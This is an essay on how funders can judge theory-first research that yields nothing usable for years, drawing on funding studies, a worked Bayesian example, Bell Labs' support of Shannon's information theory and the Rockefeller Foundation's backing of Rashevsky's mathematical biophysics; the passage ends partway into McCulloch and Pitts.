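# How funders have judged theoretical research that produces nothing usable for years

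## What a funder can observe before a theory pays off

Governments, companies and foundations that fund research usually want to know within a few years whether the money did any good. Often they can find out, as when an agency that funds work on cheaper solar power checks the cost of a solar cell every year. A theory-first program gives funders much less to observe because it aims first at concepts, definitions and theorems, and only later, sometimes decades later, at applications. Claude Shannon's theory of communication, from Bell Labs, is probably the most famous success of this kind of research.

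A long-term theoretical research program has no deliverable in its early years. A deliverable is an output that a funder can use or check without being an expert, such as a device, working software or a confirmed prediction. A theorem does not qualify. A competent mathematician or proof-checking software can confirm that the proof is correct, but a funder who wants to know whether the theorem will lead to anything useful has to ask an expert, who may be wrong.

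In 1993 the US Congress passed a law requiring every federal agency to measure and report its results annually. The National Academies' *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999) considered how this could apply to research. It accepted milestones for applied work, such as developing a solar cell. For basic research, it concluded that usefulness can't be measured year by year, only by looking back over a much longer period, and that annual attempts can do harm. Setting milestones requires knowing in advance what steps the work will take. People who work on fundamentals normally change their goals along the way, so a missed milestone may mean that they learned something, and they may have proved a theorem on schedule because they chose an easy one. Good and bad theory programs alike tend to have no products or experiments to show in year three.

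A National Academies committee used satellite navigation as an example. Isidor Rabi's work on molecular beams in the late 1930s and a method that Norman Ramsey invented in 1949 became the scientific basis of atomic clocks, and so of GPS. The committee pointed out that reviewers assessing that physics each year would have found excellent work and no hint of GPS.

The question is pressing now because of agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical work on what reasoning, deciding and having goals are, which aims to make advanced AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, began the agenda, and Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, reviewed part of it in 2016 and 2017. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) presents an example of this kind of mathematics, a theorem by Richens and Everitt. Suppose someone changes an agent's surroundings in many small ways and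 tells the agent each time what has changed. If the agent still chooses almost as well as possible every time, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of whatever in the world bears on its goal. The theorem establishes something about what competence requires, but it isn't yet a usable tool. It assumes that the observer already knows the agent's goal and can query the agent without limit, and Levine lists as an open problem how many queries would be enough in practice. Meanwhile, AI systems keep improving. Levine cites measurements of the longest software tasks that AI completes about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and reached about sixteen hours by May 2026, so a theory that needs twenty years may come too late. Funders are still choosing projects despite this uncertainty.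 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, picked 60 of the more than 800 applications to the first round of its fund for alignment (research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend).

### Two ways to be wrong

A funder can drop a program that would have paid off or keep one that never will. In *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008) counted both kinds of mistake at the European Molecular Biology Organization, which supports young life scientists. They looked up what 965 approved and rejected applicants went on to publish and how often other researchers cited it. In both schemes studied, approved applicants went on to publish about 31% more papers than rejected ones, but between 26% and 48% of the decisions turned out wrong in one direction or the other.

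Such a count was possible because nearly all the rejected biologists kept publishing. A small theory group that loses its only funder may stop working, and then nobody finds out what it would have produced. So funders see their failed grants in their own accounts but rarely learn about the successes they turned away. One would expect this to make them too cautious about long theoretical work, though that is hard to show without knowing what the rejected groups would have produced.

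The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its successive theories predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. Paul Feyerabend objected that if grant-givers must cut off degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered, and if they don't have to, the label places no limit on what they fund. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a programme that recovered after being judged degenerating. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, made that judgment about the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment. In 1987 James Flynn documented large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead of the hereditarian one.

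Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, set no time limit for judging that a programme has failed. He thought it rational to stay with a risky programme if its adherents admit how badly it is doing. But he also wrote that "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." A salaried philosopher can tolerate that, but a group that lives on grants probably wouldn't survive it, so Feyerabend's objection stands, and the funder still has to guess whether a programme will pay off.

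### Seven signals

A signal is anything a funder can observe early that might show whether a program will pay off. With theory there are seven to go on:

- the researchers' record, usually on other problems;
- praise from close colleagues, who work on the same questions;
- praise from outside experts, who can follow the work but have no stake in it;
- a precisely stated problem, meaning one where two people would agree on whether somebody had solved it;
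- intermediate theorems, which fall short of the goal but lie (one hopes) on the way to it;
- use by other researchers for purposes of their own;
- contact with a working system or an experiment, even a toy one.

Praise from close colleagues is one sign a funder can observe before a theory pays off, but it can mislead. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. Scores predicted later papers and citations only when the reviewer's own publications were close to the proposal. Even these close reviewers were accurate mainly when they were negative, and they made large errors when they were enthusiastic. This suggests that a close colleague's doubts deserve more weight than their praise. It is unclear how far the finding applies to theory,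 because a closed circle of theorists can produce papers and citations among themselves.

Intermediate theorems can give a false impression of progress, as Lakatos described in the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap set out to show how facts can partially confirm a scientific theory. That raised sub-problems, which raised further sub-problems, and he solved a fair number of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the programme looked busy and progressive to its proponents while it drifted away from its original aim, and it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted that a programme may drift to a better problem than the one it started from, but he objected when the only problems left were ones the programme itself had created. A funder can watch for this only if somebody wrote down the original problem precisely enough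 to show how far the work has moved from it.

Use by other researchers is harder to fake, though a citation alone takes little effort. In agent foundations, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does more than cite earlier work. It takes Demski and Garrabrant's idea of embedded agency, in which an agent models itself as part of its environment, and builds on it a mathematical framework for several learning agents that must predict one another. This is still theory built on theory, however, so a funder who wants to see the idea used in a working system must still wait.

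### A worked example

How far should a signal move a funder? The numbers that follow are invented.

Start with the base rate, the share of programs of a given kind that pay off, before the funder knows anything about the particular one. Let it be 5%. Now suppose that a signal, say praise from outside experts, appears in 60% of the programs that succeed and in 20% of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more often a signal appears in programs that succeed than in programs that fail, so here it is 60/20, or 3. For 1,000 programs the figures work out like this:

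| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Signal absent | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 programs with the signal, 30 succeed, or about 14%. Calculating with odds gives the same answer faster. The odds of success are 1 to 19 before the signal, and the signal triples them to 3 to 19.

A rise in the chance of success from 5% to 14% can change a funder's decision, even though the program will still most likely fail. If a success is worth ten times what a program costs, funding breaks even at a 10% chance. A funder who ignores the signal gets back 50 cents on the dollar, on average, and one who uses it gets back about $1.36. Someone who funds all 220 programs with the signal will fund 190 that fail and miss 20 that would have succeeded, but will still have decided well. One failed grant is therefore very little evidence about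 a funder's judgment.

The value of a success matters as much as the signal does. If a success were worth forty times the cost, even a program without the signal, with a 2.6% chance of success, would just about pay, so a funder would no longer need the signal to decide whether to fund it. The signal would still help a funder who cannot afford every program to rank them. Two independent signals with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise a 5% chance of success to about 32%. But real signals are seldom independent. Colleagues praise researchers partly because of their record, so a funder who gives full weight to both the praise and the record counts some of the evidence twice.

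Good counts for theory are hard to find, but biomedicine has some that bear on the 5% base rate. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) reports on 101 papers published in leading basic-science journals from 1979 to 1983, all of which clearly promised a major clinical application. About two decades later, 27 of the technologies had reached a randomised trial, 19 had at least one positive result, five were in licensed use and one was in wide use. The base rate is therefore 5% if success means licensed use, or 1% if it means wide use. At 1%, the invented signal raises the chance of success only to about 3%, and a success would have to be worth 34 times the cost. The base rate also depends on the comparison group. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* reports that regulators had approved 5% of 281 therapies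 first tried in animals more than ten years before, but the share was 1% for diseases of the circulatory system and 20% for cancer (of only 15 therapies). Someone who wants a base rate for agent foundations first has to decide which programs resemble it, and could easily choose a flattering set.

### What a history of successes leaves out

Suppose a historian studies successful theory-first programs and finds the signal in 60% of them. A funder also needs the rate among failed programs, 20% in the example, but failures leave few records. Learning only from successes produces survivorship bias. If 60% of failed programs also had the signal, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of success stays at 5%. If only 5% of them had it, the ratio is 12 and the chance rises to about 39%. The historian's findings would be the same in both cases. If a success is worth ten times the cost, a program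 with the signal is no longer worth funding once more than about 28% of failures also had it.

That share can also change over time. Levine mentions an automated pipeline that writes machine-checked proofs that pairs of computer programs cooperate. As proofs become easier to produce, unpromising research programs will have theorems too, so intermediate theorems will probably be weaker evidence of promise than they were in older cases.

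Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, described a worse version of the problem for companies. Risky practices make results vary more, and the firms with the worst results disappear from view. Among the survivors, a risky practice can therefore look like a cause of success even if it has no relation to performance across all firms. The analogue in research funding is patience. Every theory that succeeded after twenty years had someone who kept funding it, but so did the most expensive failures, which hardly anyone writes about. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2004) quotes Denrell as saying that people call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it does not.

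The National Academies committee believed that expert judgments of research quality, relevance and leadership are good predictors of eventual usefulness. That may be true, but the GPS story cannot establish this, because it doesn't show how many equally excellent lines of physics led to nothing anyone uses. The committee partly recognized this problem, since it asked for historical reviews of diverse programs, including those without a practical outcome.

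Choosing the sample before the results are known avoids studying only the successes. The 101 papers that Ioannidis describes were chosen for what they promised, so they include failures that can be compared with the successes. Papers with an author from industry were about ten times as likely to lead to experiments in humans. This is not quite a likelihood ratio, and a human experiment is a long way from a treatment, but a funder can learn something from this kind of comparison. Historians of theory have mostly had to start with a famous result and trace it back to the people who paid for it.

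## Bell Labs and information theory, 1925 to the 1980s

American telephone subscribers paid for information theory. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the country's telephone service as a government-regulated monopoly. In 1925 it and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, combined their engineering departments to form Bell Telephone Laboratories. A few pennies of every dollar that customers spent on toll calls went to research and development, according to Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*. This steady income let managers back work that might not make money for decades, if ever.

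Noll (2015), in *Memories*, estimates that in the mid-1960s AT&T spent about 2.8% of its revenue on research and development, and about 0.3% on research alone. Bell Labs then had more than 14,000 employees, of whom about 6% worked in the formal Research Area. Most of the others developed particular switching and transmission systems. Noll, who was an engineer there at the time, recalls that researchers wrote no long proposals and faced no peer review. Someone with an idea only had to convince a department head. One person at AT&T objected to work on computer music and art, but research managers defended it.

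### Kelly's method

Mervin Kelly, a physicist, became director of research in 1936 and was president of Bell Labs from 1951 to 1959. He explained his method to the Royal Society in London in 1950. *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975), a memoir by an engineer who rose to run communications research under Kelly, quotes at length from his lectures and articles. Kelly set no schedule for research or the early development that followed directly from it, so theorists had no milestones to meet. Systems engineers, about a tenth of the technical staff, studied both the new knowledge and the telephone network and decided which new systems were worth building. Only the design of those systems had a timetable.

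Kelly believed that industrial research needed people as good as those in universities, with the same freedoms. During the Depression he could get them, because hardly anyone else was hiring physicists. Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, describes him talking with the young William Shockley at MIT, telephoning New York for permission to make an offer, and wanting an answer on the spot. Shockley later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. Kelly thought he could judge a man after a few moments of conversation. Pierce says he was usually right but sometimes wrong.

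He also insisted that only an expert in research could set its programs and salaries wisely. All four presidents of the laboratories up to his time had doctorates in science and had done research themselves, so the people who controlled the money at Bell Labs could also judge a theorem. As a manager, Pierce once bypassed two levels of supervision and burst into Noll's office to see a result for himself.

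Bell Labs assessed its researchers every year, and Noll describes the process in the 1960s. Each researcher handed in a list of the year's accomplishments, which could include technical memoranda, papers, talks and patents. The department heads of a division met and argued until they had ranked everybody in it. Their director settled the final order, which had eight bands, and a separate review compared it with the order of salaries. Someone who ranked high but earned little got a large raise, which closed part of the gap. Someone who produced no results could expect a transfer or a new assignment.

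This review compared researchers with their colleagues, so nobody had to decide whether a theorem would be useful within the year. *What Made Bell Labs Great*, in Invention & Technology, quotes one head of research who asked of a scientist, "Are other people thinking with his thoughts?" The ranking was hardly objective. Department heads favored their own people, and Noll recalls that personality clashes between them affected how they ranked each other's staff. One laboratory's experience can't show whether backing people works better than backing projects, which would take statistics on many grants.

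Kelly wanted researchers to work closely with development engineers without becoming development engineers themselves. After the invention of the transistor in December 1947, he assigned a separate group to refine it and left Shockley free to continue research. Shockley came up with the junction transistor, a sturdier design that became standard. Pierce thought the arrangement had hazards. Under weak leaders, he wrote, research easily drifts away from the organization's purpose, and the rest of the organization easily ignores it.

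### How far research had to bear on telephony

*How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* (Gilliam, 2023) argues that Bell Labs mostly did not let researchers do whatever they liked, despite its reputation, and the evidence supports this. Managers hired people whose dissertations matched the company's interests. Researchers could not refuse a request for help from an engineer in development. James Fisk, a later president, estimated that of a thousand scientific problems, about a hundred would be interesting, but only one or two would reward both science and the company. He wanted researchers to find those one or two by themselves.

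Pierce had more freedom than most when he arrived in 1936. His managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and then left him alone, which he found confusing and, in retrospect, almost cruel. He worked out what to do by talking to people who needed better tubes for their amplifiers.

Bell Labs could set strict limits on research. In 1932 Karl Jansky, whose job was to find the sources of static on transatlantic radio calls, discovered that some of it came from interstellar space. The discovery began radio astronomy, but Invention & Technology reports that managers barred him from pursuing it. A few years earlier, Clinton Davisson had to persuade his managers to let him do the work on electron waves that won him a Nobel Prize. The limits had evidently loosened by 1964, when two Bell Labs scientists, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, discovered the cosmic background radiation with a radio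 antenna.

Kelly loosened the rules for a few people in 1938, when he set up a small group, including Shockley, that could choose its own problems within semiconductor physics. He told his superiors in 1940 that such studies would not "bring immediate results applicable to our business", but were so basic in approach that they might prove very important. Few funders recorded their expectations so plainly at the time. Even this group, though, worked on a subject that Kelly hoped would yield a replacement for the costly mechanical switches in telephone exchanges.

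### Shannon, 1941 to 1948

Claude Shannon joined Bell Labs in 1941, at first as a government contractor. Invention & Technology presents him as one of those drawn by freedom from teaching and grant applications. But in IEEE Spectrum's *A Man in a Hurry*, Shannon himself recalled that he saw the war coming, didn't want to be drafted, and thought he would contribute more by working full-time for the war effort.

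When Shannon joined Bell Labs, his new managers could see an excellent record on problems other than communication, which *The Essential Message* (Guizzo, 2003) traces in detail. He had already spent the summer of 1937 there. His master's thesis at MIT, which won an engineering prize, showed that engineers could use the algebra of logic, in which every statement is true or false, to design circuits of relays, the switches that route telephone calls. He had also written a doctoral dissertation on genetics. He had published nothing on communication, though he had described some early ideas in a letter in 1939 and had begun to model messages as random processes at Princeton in 1940.

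Bell Labs put Shannon in its mathematics department, which advised other departments and the military but also let its members explore problems of their own. Officially he worked on two wartime tasks, the first of which was how to aim anti-aircraft guns. Instruments that tracked a plane gave jittery readings, and a gun had to fire at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Shannon and his colleagues noted that smoothing such readings resembles separating a telephone signal from noise.

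Shannon's other task was cryptography. Bell Labs was building a secret telephone link between Washington and London that turned speech into numbers and combined them with a random key, and Shannon had to check that nobody could break the method. In 1945 he wrote a classified report on the mathematics of secrecy, and in a footnote he promised a later paper on the transmission of information.

In a conversation printed in Price (1984), Shannon told the engineer Robert Price that he had started with information theory and had used cryptography as "a way of legitimatizing the work." Price had suggested that cryptography came first, as Shannon's cryptography report makes it appear. Shannon had worked out much of the theory between 1940 and 1945, a good deal of it at home. He wasn't ready to write it up as a theory of communication, but in a cryptography report he could write up anything in any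 shape. Parts of the 1948 paper came word for word from that report. He did grant that each subject had influenced the other. The two problems are closely related, since a cryptographer tries to leave an eavesdropper uncertain about a message and a communication engineer tries to leave the receiver certain of it.

A manager could have learned very little about the theory before 1948, because Shannon kept it in his head and wrote no drafts. His friend Barney Oliver heard the ideas early and understood them, according to Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented*. But in 1947 Shannon asked Brockway McMillan, the mathematician in the next office, to help prove a theorem, and explained it so obscurely that McMillan couldn't. Alan Turing, who visited in 1943 and was well qualified to judge the ideas, doubted that they were heading in the right direction. The only clear signal available to a funder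 was Shannon's record as a researcher.

### What Shannon proved

Shannon began from a paper of 1928 by Ralph Hartley, also of Bell Labs. Hartley wanted a measure of information that would allow engineers to compare the telegraph, the telephone and television. He counted the messages that a sender could have chosen and took the logarithm, so that a telegram of twenty letters carries twice as much information as one of ten. This treats all messages as equally likely. Shannon took their probabilities into account. For a coin that lands heads with probability *p* and tails with probability *q*, the information in one toss, in bits, is

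H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q.

A toss of a fair coin gives 1 bit of information, while a toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives about 0.88 bits because the result is easier to guess. This number also limits compression, so a record of 1,000 tosses of the unfair coin can shrink to about 880 binary digits on average, and no code can do better without losing information.

Shannon's result about noise surprised engineers more. They normally reduced errors by raising the power or repeating the message, but repetition makes errors rarer only by slowing transmission. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a maximum rate in bits per second, and that at any rate below it, suitable codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes.

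The proof relies on long blocks of signal. Noise can turn each transmitted block into any of a fan of likely received blocks, as Shannon had sketched for McMillan. If the sender uses only blocks whose fans hardly overlap, the receiver can tell which one was sent. Shannon showed that randomly chosen blocks almost always work if they are long enough and the rate is below capacity. Good codes are therefore plentiful, but the proof doesn't supply one that a machine can decode in a reasonable time, and finding such codes took decades.

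For a channel with bandwidth *B* in hertz, signal power *S* and evenly spread random noise of power *N*, the capacity is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second, which is the bandwidth multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of 1,001 (about 9.97). Doubling the signal power would add only about 3,000 bits per second, whereas doubling the bandwidth at the same signal-to-noise ratio would double the capacity. An engineer could now tell how much improvement was still possible and which improvements were worth paying for.

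A standard AT&T modem of 1962 sent 300 bits per second, 1% of the limit that information theory predicted. Modems reached 28,800 bits per second in 1994, under an international standard. Good, practical codes took about as long. Robert Gallager devised very good ones at MIT in the early 1960s, but they needed too much computation for the hardware of the time, and most engineers forgot them. In 1993 a group in France presented turbo codes, which came close to capacity and were practical to decode, and researchers soon rediscovered Gallager's codes. A funder who insisted on seeing a working system near the predicted limit would have waited about 45 years.

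### The reception

Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" appeared in 1948 in the Bell System Technical Journal. Guizzo reports that veteran engineers hardly welcomed it, that some readers found it confusing and badly written, and that even some of Shannon's colleagues thought it interesting but not very useful. Others saw its importance at once, including Robert Fano at MIT, who helped to develop the theory.

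Joseph Doob, a leading probability theorist, reviewed Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" in 1949 for *Mathematical Reviews*. He found the discussion suggestive rather than mathematical, and wrote that it was not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions were honorable. Shannon's proofs did have gaps, which McMillan and others closed in the 1950s. But a funder who took Doob's complaint about rigor as a judgment of the theory's value would have made a bad mistake. Doob and Turing are exceptions to the Danish finding that the doubts of experts close to the work are more reliable than their praise. Two cases can't overturn that finding, but they suggest asking experts exactly what they doubt.

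Other researchers' use of information theory was evidence that it mattered, but their enthusiasm could also mislead, because a good part of that use came to nothing. Within a few years people were applying the theory to psychology, economics and much else, and in 1956 Shannon complained in print that it had become a bandwagon. Thirty years later, Pierce was still complaining, in a letter to Noll, that the theory had "a strange fascination for the wooly headed."

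Bell Labs missed at least one of Shannon's practical ideas. Around 1949 he proposed that many users could share a radio channel if each sent a different noise-like signal. Price recalls that colleagues thought the idea was clever but that nothing further happened. Mobile telephone networks used a version of it in the 1990s.

### What the case is worth as evidence

Bell Labs is a weak test of whether funders can recognize a promising theory, because nobody there had to decide whether to fund information theory. Managers hired Claude Shannon, a gifted mathematician, gave him urgent work, and let him think about the theory at night. If it had failed, they would still have had his work on fire control and cryptography. The theory cost AT&T almost nothing extra, so his managers deserve credit for hiring him and tolerating his other interests, but less for foresight.

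Once information theory had made Shannon famous, Bell Labs backed his own choice of problems. Gilliam thinks he achieved little with that freedom compared with his earlier years. Shannon left for MIT in 1956 and told his supervisor, Hendrik Bode, that his liberty at Bell Labs had always seemed "something of a special favor."

The mathematics department had other successes. Bode's methods for designing feedback systems are still in engineering textbooks, and in 1950 Richard Hamming published the codes that let computers correct their own errors. These successes make it less likely that Shannon's was a lucky accident. A funder would also want to know how many of the department's private explorations led nowhere, but histories of the laboratories seldom include that number.

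Records survive of some failures elsewhere at Bell Labs. Noll remembers managers ending whole areas of research after years without significant results, including one on pigeons and intelligence. They also dropped a long effort to send calls through metal waveguides, which optical fiber eventually replaced. The most notorious failure was the Picturephone, a video telephone that cost more than $500 million to develop and that customers didn't want. Managers misjudged it even though they had a working system to evaluate, and their only consumer research was a demonstration at the 1964 World's Fair. They also saw no value in the Arpanet, from which the internet grew, although that system was also working.

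The most serious objection to drawing lessons from Bell Labs is that monopoly income explains its record. Riordan points out that General Electric and IBM, which also did basic research, had monopolies or near-monopolies too. But money can't be the whole explanation, because AT&T was already a near-monopoly in 1930, when, according to Invention & Technology, Bell Labs didn't stand out among the best industrial laboratories. It pulled ahead after Kelly took over research. Gertner adds that other telephone companies around the world didn't fund work like Shannon's. AT&T didn't fund research automatically either. Kelly twice submitted his resignation because he thought important work was short of money, and both times he got the money. Still, the Depression, the war and the rise of semiconductor physics overlapped with Kelly's time in charge, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was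 due to him.

The breakup of AT&T in 1984 is a better test, because the company's prospects changed before the laboratory's habits did. Noll compared budgets and staff a few years later and found that research and development had held up well. But AT&T now had competitors, and it could no longer assume that it would own the network in which a discovery might prove useful twenty years later. Research without a likely return within several years became hard to justify. Penzias, by then in charge of research, continued the old practices until 1990 and then reorganized Bell Labs around the company's near-term needs. Good managers and a healthy budget were not enough to sustain long-term research once the company could no longer expect to benefit from it.

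A foundation could copy more of this than a company could. Its endowment can provide steady income, and it doesn't need to profit from the work it pays for. It can also hire experts to make its decisions and can review people instead of projects. It would have more trouble replacing the telephone network, which gave Hartley his question and gave the mathematicians useful work to do while their own ideas were unfinished. Pierce, who had seen both industry and universities, thought that a research institute with no ties to teaching, manufacturing or operations was "a terribly sterile idea."

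## Rockefeller's mathematical biology and Sloan's cognitive science, 1934 to the 1990s

Shannon could work on his theory at Bell Labs because the telephone company employed him for other reasons. A foundation that wants a new theory usually has to pay for the theoretical work itself. The Rockefeller Foundation backed a physicist in the 1930s who wanted to give biology a mathematical basis. Four decades later, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation backed researchers from six disciplines who hoped to build a single science of the mind.

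### A physicist among biologists

Warren Weaver directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932 to 1955. According to the Foundation's *Warren Weaver comes to the Foundation*, he wanted to apply the methods of the physical sciences to "the problems of living matter." Nicolas Rashevsky, a Russian émigré with a doctorate in theoretical physics, seemed to offer that. He worked at Westinghouse, the electrical company, on how tiny droplets in a liquid grow and split. Abraham (2004), in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics*, says he asked a biologist at a social occasion whether living cells divide the same way. The biologist replied that nobody knew or could know, because this was biology.

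By 1933 Rashevsky had published 12 papers in life-science journals. Westinghouse laid him off in March 1934, during the Depression. In April he moved to the University of Chicago on a one-year fellowship from the General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity, which then paid part of his salary as an assistant professor. He called his subject mathematical biophysics and believed it would do for experimental biology what mathematical physics had done for experimental physics.

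His 1933 model of nerve excitation is a good example of his method. Experimenters already knew that a weak electric current has to flow for longer than a strong one before a nerve fires. Rashevsky supposed that the current builds up two substances in the nerve, an exciting one with concentration *e* and an inhibiting one with concentration *i*, and that the nerve fires when *e* exceeds *i*. At rest the concentrations are e₀ and i₀, with e₀ the smaller. For a current *I*, he wrote

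de/dt = K I − k(e − e₀)

di/dt = M I − m(i − i₀),

where K, k, M and m are constants. In each equation the current pushes the concentration up, and the last term pulls it back towards its resting level. Rashevsky assumed that the inhibiting substance returns to rest much more slowly than the exciting one. During a brief current *i* therefore stays close to i₀, and the nerve fires once *e* has climbed that far. Solving the first equation gives the time *t* that this takes:

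k t = ln [ K I / (K I − k(i₀ − e₀)) ].

A current below k(i₀ − e₀)/K never excites the nerve, however long it flows. At twice that minimum the nerve fires after a time of 0.69/k, and at four times the minimum after 0.29/k. Under a long, steady current, with the constants Rashevsky chose, the inhibiting substance eventually catches up with the exciting one and the excitation stops.

Rashevsky compared his results with published measurements, but he acknowledged that Henry Blair had published the same formula for *t* in 1932, using only one substance. Measurements that fitted the formula therefore could not favor Rashevsky's theory over Blair's. Rashevsky also did not specify what the two substances in his theory were. In 1939 the neurophysiologist Bernard Katz compared Rashevsky's model with a later one by Archibald Hill and saw little fundamental difference, except that Hill had tested his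 predictions extensively by experiment.

### What biologists objected to

Physiologists of the 1930s did not object to mathematics itself. Their journals were full of calculus, and several had proposed equations for nerves. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra simplified the relations between predators and prey as drastically as Rashevsky simplified the cell, but others could solve their equations and compare the answers with real populations.

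Rashevsky seldom offered predictions. At a 1936 meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, a biological laboratory in New York State, he presented a formula for the speed of a nerve impulse. Harry Grundfest, a physiologist, pointed out that one of its constants varied with the type of stimulus and the experimental setup. Others cited particular experiments and doubted that so general a theory could explain them. Rashevsky had written in 1934 that the value of a mathematical investigation does not depend on whether it ever makes contact with reality. In 1936 he added that the interest of his field lay partly in its "internal logical consistency and beauty." This left a funder with no result that could count against the theory.

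The physiologist Anton Carlson had invited Rashevsky into his department at Chicago. According to a story that Jack Cowan, Rashevsky's eventual successor, told much later, Carlson walked into Rashevsky's office, saw only a desk, a chair and Rashevsky with a pencil, and asked where his apparatus was. Rashevsky replied, "What apparatus? I am a mathematical biologist," and Carlson sent him back to the psychology department.

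### What Weaver heard, and what he did

In September 1934 Weaver got good advice from Winthrop Osterhout of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, who reported that Rashevsky was so ignorant of biology that he often made mistakes. Osterhout was inclined to think that the work contained useful suggestions, though only future research could tell. He favored supporting Rashevsky if he worked with a competent biologist and subjected his imagination to criticism. By then Rashevsky already had his fellowship. In late 1935 either Joseph Needham or Conrad Waddington at Cambridge, both sympathetic to theory, gave a foundation officer similar advice, saying that Rashevsky would benefit from time among experimenters.

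In 1936 Weaver sent some of the papers to Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang, a Danish biochemist, who explained in detail what was wrong with them. Rashevsky's calculations kept reaching points where he could continue in several ways, and he would choose one because experiments seemed to favor it or because it was mathematically simplest. As a calculation went on, the choices became more frequent, and simplicity seemed to decide more of them. Each uncertain choice made the conclusion less likely to be right. If, for example, each choice had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, a conclusion that depended on ten of them would have about an 11% chance.

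Weaver forwarded the criticism to Rashevsky, then showed it and Rashevsky's reply to the American physical chemist John Warren Williams. Williams thought the criticism entirely valid but still believed the work might lead to significant results. The foundation had meanwhile given $2,000 towards publishing Rashevsky's book *Mathematical Biophysics*, which appeared in 1938 to mixed reviews. One reviewer noted that much of it depended on postulates that nobody could yet verify by experiment.

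Weaver's enthusiasm had cooled by March 1938. He opposed giving Rashevsky any help beyond the foundation's general support for biology at Chicago. But he wanted to keep paying for the training of Alston Householder, a mathematician in Rashevsky's group who was spending much of his time on the biological literature.

Editors of biology journals were also losing patience. The editor of *Growth* told Rashevsky that very few of his subscribers would appreciate the group's papers. Weaver gave Rashevsky little encouragement when he proposed a journal of his own, but in 1939 Rashevsky started the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics* with help from a psychologist at Chicago. His former student Alvin Weinberg later noted that because Rashevsky edited the journal himself, his papers there did not get the peer review that established journals required. From then on, funders could learn very little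 from the number of papers the group published.

The foundation stayed involved for more than a decade after that, at low cost. In 1948 Weaver had reservations about the work but considered the group the most important center for mathematical biology in the United States. He also thought it had trained some excellent people. The next year the foundation granted $7,500 over three years, on condition that the university raise as much from a new source, which it did.

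In September 1950 Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, told Weaver that he could not get a critical estimate of what Rashevsky's work was worth. Weaver guessed that, of 20 well-informed scientists, five would have no use for it and 15 would want somebody to support it, though only about five of those 15 would be very confident of success. Weaver disliked Rashevsky's habit of writing many short papers full of references to his other short papers. Their subjects in the previous decade had included cancer, the sizes of cities and the locomotion of snakes. Weinberg thought this range left Rashevsky hardly any chance to put a single model to a crucial test. Still, Weaver hoped Chicago would continue the experiment without expanding it, and saw a good chance that biologists would take it seriously if progress continued for another five or ten years. He also said his own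 foundation was very unlikely to contribute much.

Sixteen years after the first grant, Weaver was still guessing what experts thought, though he could have written to the 20 scientists and asked them.

The foundation never declared the program a failure. In November 1951 Weaver wrote that the foundation's role was to help at the early, adventurous stage, and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and others now supported Rashevsky. Rashevsky suggested that his new mathematics of social behavior might count as adventurous again, but Weaver did not accept this, and the last grant ran out in July 1952. Leaving once other funders arrive is a reasonable rule for a foundation that wants to start new work, but it also means the foundation doesn't have to decide whether that work was any good.

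The group then shrank from seven full-time members in June 1953 to three, for reasons that remain in dispute. The university had a deficit and a new chancellor with little interest in esoteric work. Robert Rosen, a former student of Rashevsky's, recalled that the university cut the budget because Rashevsky refused to get rid of colleagues suspected of Communist sympathies. The NIH did not renew two grants. Molecular biology was also attracting attention and money, and the Rockefeller Archive Center suggests that it appealed to the foundation because it relied on trained observers and on precise, elaborate technology. With so many possible causes, the collapse is weak evidence about the quality of the theory.

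### The neuron paper of 1943

"A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity," which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in Rashevsky's *Bulletin* in 1943, was the most important paper to come out of Rashevsky's circle. Pitts was a self-taught teenage logician who attended classes at Chicago without ever registering as a student. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap introduced him to Rashevsky, whose group he had joined by 1940 (Abraham 2002, *(Physio)logical Circuits*). He began by simplifying Householder's model of nerve circuits. McCulloch, a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, had wanted for years to describe the activity of neurons in logical terms but lacked the training in logic. He presented his ideas to Rashevsky's seminar in 1941.

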